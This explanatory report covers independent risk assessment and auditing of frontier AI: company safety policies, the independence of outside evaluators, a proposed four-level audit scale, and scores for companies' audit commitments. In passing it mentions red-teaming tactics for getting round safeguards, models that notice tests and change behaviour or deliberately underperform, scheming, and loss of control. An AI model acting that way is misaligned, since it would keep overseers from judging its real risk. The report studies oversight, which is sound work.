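# Independent risk assessment of frontier AI and its absence from company safety policies

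## What an independent risk assessment is

In an independent risk assessment, people outside the company that built an AI model judge how likely the model is to contribute to serious harm and how severe that harm would be. This report covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is concerned with large harms, such as someone making a pathogen with a model's help, an automated attack on a power grid, or an AI system escaping its developer's control.

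For most of the field's short history, developers have done this judging themselves. At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said that under standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the summary in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

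### Company safety policies

The companies also largely write the rules they use to assess themselves. A company safety policy sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy, OpenAI a preparedness framework, and Google DeepMind a frontier safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September.

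The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each said it would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025.

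Most of these policies are built around thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company promises further measures, such as tighter security or a delayed release. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve have some provision on accountability, a term METR uses to cover both internal and external oversight, but the wording varies widely.

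*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by ETO AGORA, commits the signatories to weigh a model's capabilities, the context of its use and the strength of its safeguards. They also agreed to consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators and home governments. Because of the words "as appropriate", a company that consulted no outsiders could argue that it had kept the commitment.

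### Tests, red-teaming, assessments and audits

People in the field often use several terms interchangeably for the work outsiders do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for instance, defines "third party assessments" as evaluations that confirm a safety claim or add evidence to it. This definition makes an assessment a kind of test, which obscures the difference between a test and a judgement of risk.

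An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do by giving it questions, tasks or scenarios and analysing its responses. Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and try to get round the model's safeguards, for instance by wearing them down over a long conversation or by writing a request in unusual notation. A risk assessment draws on such tests to judge how likely and how severe harm is, and it must also consider the safeguards and the conditions of use. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test its policy promised and still have no opinion on whether the model is dangerous. When the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's body, surveyed its members' practices for *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), it acknowledged that no prescribed standards existed. Researchers have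 since proposed a scheme with four levels of assurance.

Anyone outside the developer who does any of this work is an outside assessor.

A test score alone is not a judgement of risk, because risk also depends on who can use the model and whether its safeguards stay in place. Suppose two companies each have a model that answers 70% of a set of hard virology questions correctly. One company sells access only to laboratories whose identity it has checked, while the other lets anyone download the model and remove its safeguards. The models have the same score but plainly pose different risks. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review of where AI practice departs from established risk management, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that capability tests measure what a model can do, and so "alone cannot express risk". They add that developers have little guidance on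 how to use test results in a broader model of risk.

A score can also be a poor measure of capability itself. Testers may underestimate a model by giving it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology and miss the practical skill that a weapon-maker needs. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that results hold outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Some models now appear to notice when they are being tested, and evaluators worry that such models change their behaviour to pass. Mallen still thinks evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term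 goal. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, says independent evaluations can offer "a snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, so they are only one of several inputs to a risk assessment.

### From threat model to decision

A risk assessment starts from a threat model, a plausible path from the AI system to harm. The assessor works out who the attackers are, what they can already do without AI, and at which step they usually fail. METR found that the most common threat models in company policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Ziosi and colleagues explain that general risk management standards also call for deciding at this early stage how much risk is acceptable. Deciding early matters because a company that sets the acceptable level after seeing the risk estimate can always choose one that its model meets.

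Next the assessor gathers evidence on capability, meaning whether the model can get an attacker past the step where attackers fail. One method is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. The assessor also gathers evidence on behaviour, because a model that can do something may not tend to do it. Testers look at whether the model refuses dangerous requests, keeps to the limits that its users set, and behaves the same way when it seems to recognise a test. Much of the argument depends on this evidence when the threat model has the AI system itself causing the harm, with no human attacker.

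The assessor then examines how often the safeguards hold against a determined attacker. These safeguards include the model's training to refuse harmful requests, filters that screen requests and answers, bans on suspicious accounts, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Developers also use models inside the company, often before or without public release. This internal deployment needs separate attention because filters built for customers may not cover the company's own staff or the AI agents that work alongside them.

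The assessor uses all this to estimate the harm, combining how often it would happen with how bad it would be, and compares the estimate with the tolerated level. Someone then decides whether to release the model, restrict it, hold it back, or strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment. A risk report is a document in which a developer publishes its own argument about the level of risk from its models.

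Companies usually shorten this process. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an internal team first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, then assesses safeguards and remaining risk only for models that do. If the company's own tests place a model just below the threshold, its safeguards and remaining risk may therefore never be assessed.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that 100 attempts at some attack take place every year. Without the model's help an attempt succeeds 1 time in 10,000, and with its help 1 time in 2,000. In a world without the model, the expected number of successes is 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 a year, or about one a century. If every attacker had the model's help it would be 0.05, about one every twenty years. Safeguards put the answer somewhere in between. If they deny help to 80% of attempts, then 80 attempts go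 ahead at the old odds and 20 at the new ones:

80 × 1/10,000 + 20 × 1/2,000 = 0.008 + 0.010 = 0.018 successes a year

If the safeguards deny help to only half of the attempts, the sum is different:

50 × 1/10,000 + 50 × 1/2,000 = 0.005 + 0.025 = 0.030 successes a year

Let the tolerated level be 0.02.

| Attempts denied the model's help | Expected successes a year | Average wait for a success | Within the tolerated level of 0.02? |
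|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 20 years | No |
| 50% | 0.030 | 33 years | No |
| 75% | 0.020 | 50 years | Just |
| 80% | 0.018 | 56 years | Yes |
| All | 0.010 | 100 years | Yes |

*All figures are invented.*

The model's capability, the number of attackers and the tolerated level are the same in every row, so the verdict depends only on the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. The developer's staff measure that share by testing their own filters on attacks they devised or collected, and a reader of the conclusion cannot tell whether the 80% estimate was fair or optimistic.

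Other inputs can change the result too. If the 80% stays the same but the model's help raises the odds of success to 1 in 1,000, the total is 0.028, which is over the limit. With the original figures, the result also changes if the limit applies only to the risk that the model *adds* to the 0.01 a year that exists without it. The added risk is 0.008 with the stronger safeguards and 0.02 with the weaker ones, so both pass. A company could make this second change by rewriting a definition, without running any new tests.

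Real assessments seldom have numbers this tidy, though some researchers are trying to supply them. Ziosi and colleagues describe one method that resembles the example. Analysts pick representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of events, set a baseline without AI, use test results as proxies for quantities they can't observe directly, and combine all of this statistically. Researchers have applied the method to nine models of cyber risk. Ziosi and colleagues still regard the practice as immature compared with that of the nuclear industry, where engineers trace an accident back to its root causes and forward to its possible outcomes. When nobody can justify a number for an input, the assessor has to argue in words. The conclusion then depends just as much on the developer's inputs, but the dependence is harder to see.

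### What outsiders could check

The Frontier Model Forum assigns three functions to outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation is a check of the developer's own work. It includes confirmatory review, in which an outside assessor examines whether the developer's assessment supports its conclusion. In the example, a reviewer might rerun the filter tests to see whether the result is again 80%, ask whether the test attacks resemble what a determined attacker would try, or look for weak links in the whole argument from test results to release decision. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that replication is most useful for results that are surprising or close to a threshold. The 80% result would qualify because it is close to the break-even point of 75%. The Forum also notes that a reviewer who works from documents sees how the company designed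 its safeguards but learns little about how they perform under stress.

For robustness, the assessor uses its own methods. It would attack the filters itself and produce its own figure, which might be 80% or 55%. The Forum's examples are METR and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend. Although its report is about third parties, the Forum also lets a company's own employees fill this role if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original work.

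Supplementation means that outside experts provide knowledge or labour that the company lacks. For example, a virologist might design a test for the company's internal use. This may well improve the assessment, and could even correct the 80% figure, but the virologist is helping the company assess its model rather than checking the company's judgement.

The Frontier Model Forum leaves the timing to developers, who engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Outside work complements internal processes and does not replace them. Some targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, but the Forum sees value in adding robustness work for a model close to or past one.

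There are reasonable arguments for this position. A company's staff know its systems better than outsiders do, few outside groups can do rigorous work securely, every assessment takes time and computing power, and a badly timed one may yield little. But "far from a threshold" is itself a finding of the developer's tests, so how closely outsiders can examine that finding depends on the finding itself. A company that sincerely believes in its 80% also has the least reason to invite someone to check it.

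### Five questions about independence

Whether an outside assessor is independent depends on who chooses the assessor, who pays, who sets the scope of the work, what the assessor may see, and who controls publication. Studies summarised by Ziosi and colleagues found that in many early "external" AI audits, the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto the publication of negative results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

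An assessor chosen by the developer has to hope that the developer will choose it again. The assessors' main response to such worries is AEF-1, a standard from their association, the AI Evaluator Forum, that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), so the assessors helped write the rules on their own independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical post on his personal blog, argues that the standard cannot address the influence of hoped-for future access on current work. He also points to its checklist question on employment, which covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, and so would miss a pending job offer or a recent consulting contract. These gaps don't show that any particular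 finding was distorted. One remedy in the literature is for a regulator to keep a list of qualified assessors and rotate the assignments.

Money raises a similar difficulty, which working for free does not fully remove. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and it never accepts funding that depends on the result. METR takes no fee from AI companies, but they give it access to unreleased models and let it use their products without paying for all the computing. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". In September 2026, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for funding that would continue even after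 an unflattering report. Other proposals would have governments pay, or have companies pay into a common pool.

Scope covers which risks the assessor examines, by what methods, and for how long. A short deadline limits the choice of methods, even for an assessor with the right to choose them. SecureBio keeps that right, but before the release of OpenAI's Astra model it had agreed on five business days for its tests and, as NPR found in its disclosure, received four, so it narrowed its assessment. AEF-1 gives twenty business days as the minimum that an independent evaluation often needs. Ziosi and colleagues cite research finding that when the developer controls the terms, assessors drift towards quick, quantitative techniques and away from slower investigation of how people will use a system.

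The industry and its assessors disagree most about access. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want assessors to have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to the data of customers and other third parties. These assessors would be embedded in the company, with access to its internal systems and staff. The developers' worry about theft and leaks is serious, and Ziosi and colleagues find no consensus on how to balance it against what assessors need to do their work. But they conclude that access to a model's outputs alone is too little for a rigorous safety assessment. The 80% figure is an example. An assessor who can only type requests into the finished product can find some attacks that get through, but would need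 the company's logs to learn what share of real attempts the filters stop. The assessor would also need a version of the model with the safeguards off, which SecureBio says it requests, to learn what the model could do for an attacker who got past the filters.

Finally, developers often hold a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from an outside assessor's publication. Some redaction is hard to object to, since a report on biological risk could help an attacker. The AI Evaluator Forum signatories would put a time limit on the right and restrict it to protecting intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information before it publishes, but does not let them hide unfavourable results, and it states whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions. *Audit Cards* (2025),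 a proposal for how to report evaluations, would have assessors publish, along with their findings, who they are, what they examined and how, what resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Without such details, a reader of a report on the invented model above could not tell whether a blacked-out line hides a trade secret or the evidence for the 80%.

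## A proposed standard: four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers

Knowing what an assessor saw and did is of limited use without a scale for how far to trust the result. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who spent seven years at the company, and more than thirty co-authors proposed such a scale in a paper on auditing frontier AI developers, the most detailed account so far of what outside assessment would involve. On the same day Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes these audits. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts.

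Under the proposal, auditors verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and they also evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Without that evaluation, a company that claims very little would pass easily. The proposal requires deep access to confidential information for both tasks.

### What the auditors would examine

The authors want auditors to assess the whole company, because an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead people about the danger. For example, an auditor may find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled while the company's researchers use a more capable model with wider permissions and fewer filters. The company may also loosen a filter or give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit ends. Or the public interface may be secure while the servers that store the model's weights are not, so a thief could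 copy the weights and run the model without any of the filters. The authors call such mistakes abstraction errors and consider them common.

An audit would cover models in development, models for internal use, versions built for particular customers, and the company's information security. Auditors would ask what computing hardware the company has and what runs on it. They would also examine governance, including who can approve a release, how staff report incidents, and whether the culture tolerates cutting corners. The risks in scope are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including loss of control over an AI system), theft or sabotage, and harms from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. Wider effects on society, such as economic upheaval, are out of scope.

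The authors favour more publication by companies, but they give several reasons why it isn't enough. Some dangerous systems may never be released, so the public can't test them. Companies already withhold details that could help an attacker. As systems become more complicated, their final answers reveal less about how they were produced, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test. In each case, somebody outside the company has to see the confidential material. That person can also read the unredacted version of a public report and judge whether the redactions were reasonable, which the company couldn't establish by publishing more.

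### The four levels

The proposed scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. They differ in how much an auditor sees and therefore how much the auditor has to take on trust. Audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and negligence, while those at the upper two are meant to catch lies as well.

| Level | Length of the audit | Rough cost | When the authors thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
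| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

*Estimates from January 2026. The authors call the costs very uncertain, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that significant investment begins soon.*

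At AAL-1 the auditor studies one system, mostly by sending it requests. The company provides several versions of the model, lets the auditor switch off the filters and read the model's written reasoning, and adds some internal documents and interviews. This is enough to find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, safeguards that fail in basic ways, and obvious gaps between a company's policy and its documents. But the auditor accepts the company's statements mostly without checking them, so an AAL-1 audit can't detect intentional concealment, or even an unintentional gap between what the documents describe and what staff do. The authors admit that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit at all. They are also a little inconsistent about whether such audits exist yet, since they count one of METR's reviews among the first AAL-1 audits but write elsewhere that frontier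 AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist.

At AAL-2 the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. The company gives the auditor access to part of the model's internal workings, samples of its training and testing logs, records of release decisions, and its unredacted safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe). The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the audited model is the one customers are using. An auditor with this access could catch a company that reported only its favourable test results or skipped a step its policy required. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, and so would miss a secret model that appears in none of the sampled records.

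AAL-3 gives auditors full access to the models, including their weights, and the authority to examine any system, process or decision. They stay for years and review major decisions as the company makes them. If something important changes, the certification lapses automatically. Audits at this level should expose most concealment and any large undisclosed training run. The auditors still have to trust that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. The authors think that anyone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat still shouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

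AAL-4 is for that sceptic and aims to catch even fairly small secret training runs. Several independently selected teams would work in parallel, using logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace and chips that produce signed records of what they are running. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, and employees could earn rewards for exposing hidden computing. The proposal describes this level as "treaty-grade", suitable for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. A new evasion technique, or an unknown flaw in a well-studied encryption method, could still defeat it.

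The proposal recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The latter might include, for example, any company that had, in the past year, built a system within three months of the state of the art. The proposal described AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible, but called for the leading companies to start trials. For now, even the companies with the most dangerous models would therefore undergo an audit that presumes their good faith, which is a much weaker check than most people take the word "audit" to mean.

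### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer announces that "our internal models were monitored throughout the last quarter". The methods listed for each level show fairly clearly how an auditor would check this claim, though the proposal doesn't discuss this example.

At AAL-1 the company might supply a signed statement from management, its monitoring policy, and a chart showing which team is responsible. The auditor could interview the head of that team and check the answers against the documents. But the audit covers only one system, which may not involve most of the company's internal models. If engineers turned the monitor off for nine days during a rush and nobody recorded it, the auditor would have no way to find out. The auditor could report only that nothing in the documents contradicted the claim.

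At AAL-4 the auditors would start by asking whether they have a complete list of the internal models. One way to check is to account for all the company's computing. Take a company with 10,000 AI chips and a quarter of 91 days (the figures are invented):

10,000 chips × 24 hours × 91 days = 21.84 million chip-hours

If the chips' signed records account for 21.6 million hours, 240,000 are missing, or about 1.1% of the total. That equals roughly 110 chips running continuously for the quarter, which is far too few to train a new frontier model but might be enough to run a copy of an existing one. The auditors would have to trace the missing hours to idle or broken machines before accepting the list.

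Next they would check the logs for evidence that the monitor was running alongside each model. The nine missing days would show up as a gap, and any later attempt to fill it would also be detectable. A second team would verify the result independently. Other specialists would try to start an unmonitored model to see whether the records showed it. None of this would reveal chips the company had hidden in an undisclosed building, which is one reason the authors want inspections and rewards for whistleblowers as well as cryptography.

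### Lessons from other industries

The proposal's closest model is financial auditing, in which outsiders review very sensitive information about a company and give the public a conclusion that people can use. The distinction between error and fraud, on which the four levels depend, also comes from financial auditing. Its failures are just as relevant. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditors had a great deal to lose by upsetting their client, and sometimes had to judge work that their own firm had helped design. After Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. According to the proposal, financial audits still have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, although much of the public believes they are guaranteed to catch it.

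The proposal cites aviation as a warning about self-certification. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. An AI company's own safety team is in an uncomfortably similar position, since its members also judge a product that their employer is in a hurry to sell.

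Product safety is a more hopeful precedent. Independent laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories test products ranging from toys to electronics, and manufacturers pay for the tests because shops, insurers and customers want the safety mark. The authors conclude that auditors will appear if enough people demand audits. They add that voluntary demand has often failed to cover a whole industry, and that regulation was needed to bring in the rest. In the European Union, manufacturers may declare many products safe themselves, but an accredited outside body has to check the high-risk ones.

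The comparison has limits, because AI auditors would have to invent many of their tests while the product keeps changing. A laboratory that tests a vacuum cleaner's battery, Brundage's own example, knows what a fire is and how to start one. Food safety, another of the paper's comparisons, draws on a century of research.

### Independent auditors, and enough of them

The authors would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, and auditing firms from selling consulting services to their audit clients. Firms should not get a large share of their revenue from one client. Other professions often cap this share at 10% or 15%, but the authors suspect that AI auditors may need a higher cap because there are so few frontier developers. People who move from a developer to an auditor would face a waiting period.

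The authors are less definite about who should pay for audits. They consider it a danger that companies choose and pay their own auditors, and at AAL-3 they require someone other than the developer to pay. For the lower levels they recommend no particular system, only urgent research into alternatives such as payment by insurers or from a common pool, with progress by the end of 2026. The developer could therefore still pay its own auditor under the two levels they recommend for immediate use.

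They would also set up an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board. This nonprofit would need government approval for its standards and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Private auditors would still do most of the audits. The paper argues that governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise and to keep up with the industry, and that it is safer not to give one institution all the power over AI oversight.

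Very few people are available to do this work. The paper estimates that specialised organisations, including government institutes, employ perhaps a few hundred people on frontier AI. Kahn points out that people with the right skills often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Brundage proposes assembling teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities. The paper also recommends accreditation, training for academics who could audit part-time, and some legal protection for auditors who report in good faith.

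But the shortage of experts makes the rules on independence harder to apply. Many experts own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one, and excluding them all might leave too few. The authors would let them work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, with disclosure, under a lead auditor who has no shares. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could be in charge only in name while the subcontractor does the real work.

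### The authors' interest in the outcome

If companies and governments adopted the proposal, demand for auditors would grow enormously, so it matters whether the people behind it would profit. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI is a think tank and isn't interested in conducting audits itself. His own announcement, *The Launch of AVERI*, is slightly less categorical. It mentions plans for pilot audits, intended to show that such audits are feasible. Brundage also expects AVERI to do some of the work of checking the quality of others' audits, though without formal authority.

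AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and writes standards for them, and Brundage told Kahn that the company values audits as a way to check compliance with those standards. The paper cites one of the insurer's proposed standards as an example of how audits could affect the terms of insurance. Current and former employees of AI companies have also given money. Brundage lists offers of free computing credits from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others. He says no donor provides most of the funding.

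AVERI's staff also helped to write AEF-1, the assessors' standard on minimum conditions for evaluations, and the paper recommends judging assessments by it. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants something more demanding. All this gives AVERI a reason to believe that audits work, which could bias its estimates of their cost and feasibility, though it gives the institute no direct reason to favour lenient audits.

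### Cost, leaks, paperwork and missing standards

The estimated prices are small for a large AI company but not for the charities that now support much of this work. AVERI's entire $7.5 million would buy seven AAL-2 audits at the authors' lowest estimate. The authors say that the level should match the risk, so that nobody pays for an AAL-4 audit of a fairly harmless system, and that automation should reduce some of the costs. They accept that even a light audit might deter a small company from launching a product. Careless companies would also gain an advantage if only careful ones paid for audits, so the authors want every frontier developer to take part. They hope that insurers, investors and government buyers will start to ask for audits, but doubt that market demand will be enough.

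Companies have a stronger objection, which is that auditors could leak their secrets. An auditor with AAL-3 access could see the weights of a model that was very expensive to train, and might work for a competitor the following month. The authors would have auditors work on company premises or company laptops, under contracts with penalties, and would divide the most sensitive information among different people. Auditors who each see one part of a company can more easily miss a danger that arises from the parts together, so the authors rely on the lead auditor to combine what they find. In the longer run, they hope cryptographic methods will let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out software that keeps both the model and the tests confidential, but only on small systems that were not in commercial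 use. For the next few years, then, protection would come mostly from vetting people and physical security.

The authors think an audit could end up certifying only that a company has good paperwork. When a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and forget its purpose, and fixed checklists would soon fall behind the technology. The authors propose stable goals with changeable methods, room for auditors to follow up on what they find, and an oversight body that sometimes repeats an audit to see whether it gets the same result. These are sensible precautions, but finance already has such a body, and by the authors' account its inspectors still keep finding audits that follow checklists mechanically and risk missing serious problems. The danger is greatest at AAL-1, where much of the evidence about the company is paperwork.

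An accurate audit may also fail to change a company's behaviour. Miranda Bogen, who led work on responsible AI at Meta and now directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said in September 2026 that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she cites the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. Brundage and his co-authors, who draw lessons from the same industries, would partly agree, since they describe auditing as a complement to regulation and also want laws on liability and whistleblowers.

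The lack of agreed standards is the hardest problem for the proposal. Dean Ball, an adviser to AVERI, wrote in early 2026 that there were no safety or security standards for frontier models. Still, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* he opposed imposing any then, because he doubted that policymakers could design them. By June the US government was in effect deciding which models companies could release, and Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* said that nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to show. In September California's governor was still seeking advice on whether the state should define an adequate audit, and had asked a group of experts to answer by November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

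The authors reply that auditors can start with the company's own policy, the applicable laws and the industry's best practices, and that experts can write further criteria where these are too vague. They concede that the laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy and say little about what it must contain. The choice of criteria affects what an audit can establish. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* contrasts an Illinois law, under which auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, with a federal draft from June 2026 that would also have them judge whether the company's measures are adequate. In the monitoring example, a company's policy might define "monitored" as reviewing one in every hundred sessions. An AAL-4 audit against that policy could establish almost beyond doubt that the company had done this, but not whether it was enough.

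## What the companies' written policies promise

If auditors check a company against its own policy, the policy's wording limits what they can find. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve policies that companies had published in line with their Seoul commitments (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

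The marks are low partly because the study takes its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to work out their practices. Its authors call the result an aspirational benchmark. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve policies.

### How SaferAI built its scores

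The study has 65 criteria in four groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them (with safeguards and security, for example) and governs the whole process. Each group counts for a quarter of the total. On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its policy never mentions the matter, 10% if it barely does, and 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% as the provision becomes more complete. A phrase like "we may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher gave the first marks on governance and another gave them on the other three groups, then two more reviewed everything for consistency.

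Amazon's result shows how the marks combine. Audit consists of two equally weighted criteria, internal audit (where Amazon got 0%) and external audit (50%), so its audit score is 25%. That score makes up a fifth of the governance group:

| Part of governance | Weight | Amazon's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 34% | 8.5 |
| Advice and challenge to management | 20% | 14% | 2.8 |
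| Audit | 20% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Oversight by the board or others | 20% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| Transparency | 5% | 67% | 3.4 |
| **Governance** | | | **21%** |

Amazon's other three groups scored 11%, 16% and 23%, and the average of the four is 18%.

Audit therefore counts for only 5% of the total. If Amazon had promised flawless internal and external audits, its overall score would have risen by less than four points. For readers who care mainly about independent assessment, the audit marks are a better guide than the overall ranking.

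A few other criteria also concern outsiders, and some carry very little weight. One is whether the company promises to let outside assessors write up their findings without interference, which counts for about 0.2 percentage points of the total under the study's weights. All twelve companies scored zero on it, so in 2025 none of their policies ruled out the kind of veto over unfavorable findings that researchers had found in early external audits.

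The choice of criteria and weights is open to dispute. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave them 20% and 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they mark only what a policy commits the company to, and Meta's is more explicit about how the company models threats. AI Lab Watch also counts things like safety research. Stelling and colleagues also note the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. If so, some of the vague wording that loses marks may be prudent.

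### The marks for audit

Internal auditors are employees who don't answer to the people responsible for the risk. External auditors come from outside the company.

| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Wording behind the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% | Internal audits of compliance, and "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework" |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | An outside review of procedural compliance about once a year |
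| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | Outside checks of security controls, and "third-party stress testing of safeguards" |
| Amazon | 0% | 50% | Red-teaming by outside firms and academics |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | "Independent third-party penetration testing", and some outside red-teaming |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | "Independent internal audit" under general company rules; a remark on the value of learning from outside review |
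| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | Internal governance reviews by an unnamed body; possible use of outside expertise |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | A promise to "regularly review our adherence"; possible use of outside expertise |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |
| Magic | 0% | 10% | Minimal reference to outsiders |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | Minimal reference to outsiders |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | No reference to audits |

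*Marks from Stelling and colleagues, for the policies they graded in 2025.*

G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, got the best mark for external audit. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its policy, so the same organisation helped both write and grade it. Still, the sentence about annual audits is clear enough that most graders would probably have marked it well. A more serious doubt is whether the promise was too easy for G42 to make. The study doesn't count G42 among the five companies with the most capable models, and it suggests that companies outside that group may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

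The external column also mixes different activities. Amazon's 50% is based on statements such as "We work with specialized firms and academics to red-team our models". Red-teamers don't check whether Amazon followed its policy or judged a risk sensibly, and the study notes that Amazon doesn't say whether the red-teamers will be independent. OpenAI gets the same 50% largely for security checks. If the column counted only firm promises of an outside check on whether the company follows its policy, only G42 and Anthropic would score above zero. Anthropic's reviewers were to check procedure, not "substantive outcomes" such as whether the safeguards worked.

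Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, at 50%, though it is unclear whether its auditors would examine AI risks and safeguards or only check whether staff had followed procedure. Seven companies scored zero. METR found that all twelve policies contain something on accountability, but its category is so broad that it includes NVIDIA's policy, which scored zero on both kinds of audit.

### Six companies, four kinds of promise

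OpenAI has two relevant documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) describes how the company wants to manage severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (28 May 2026) explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In announcing the newer document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so both documents may soon change.

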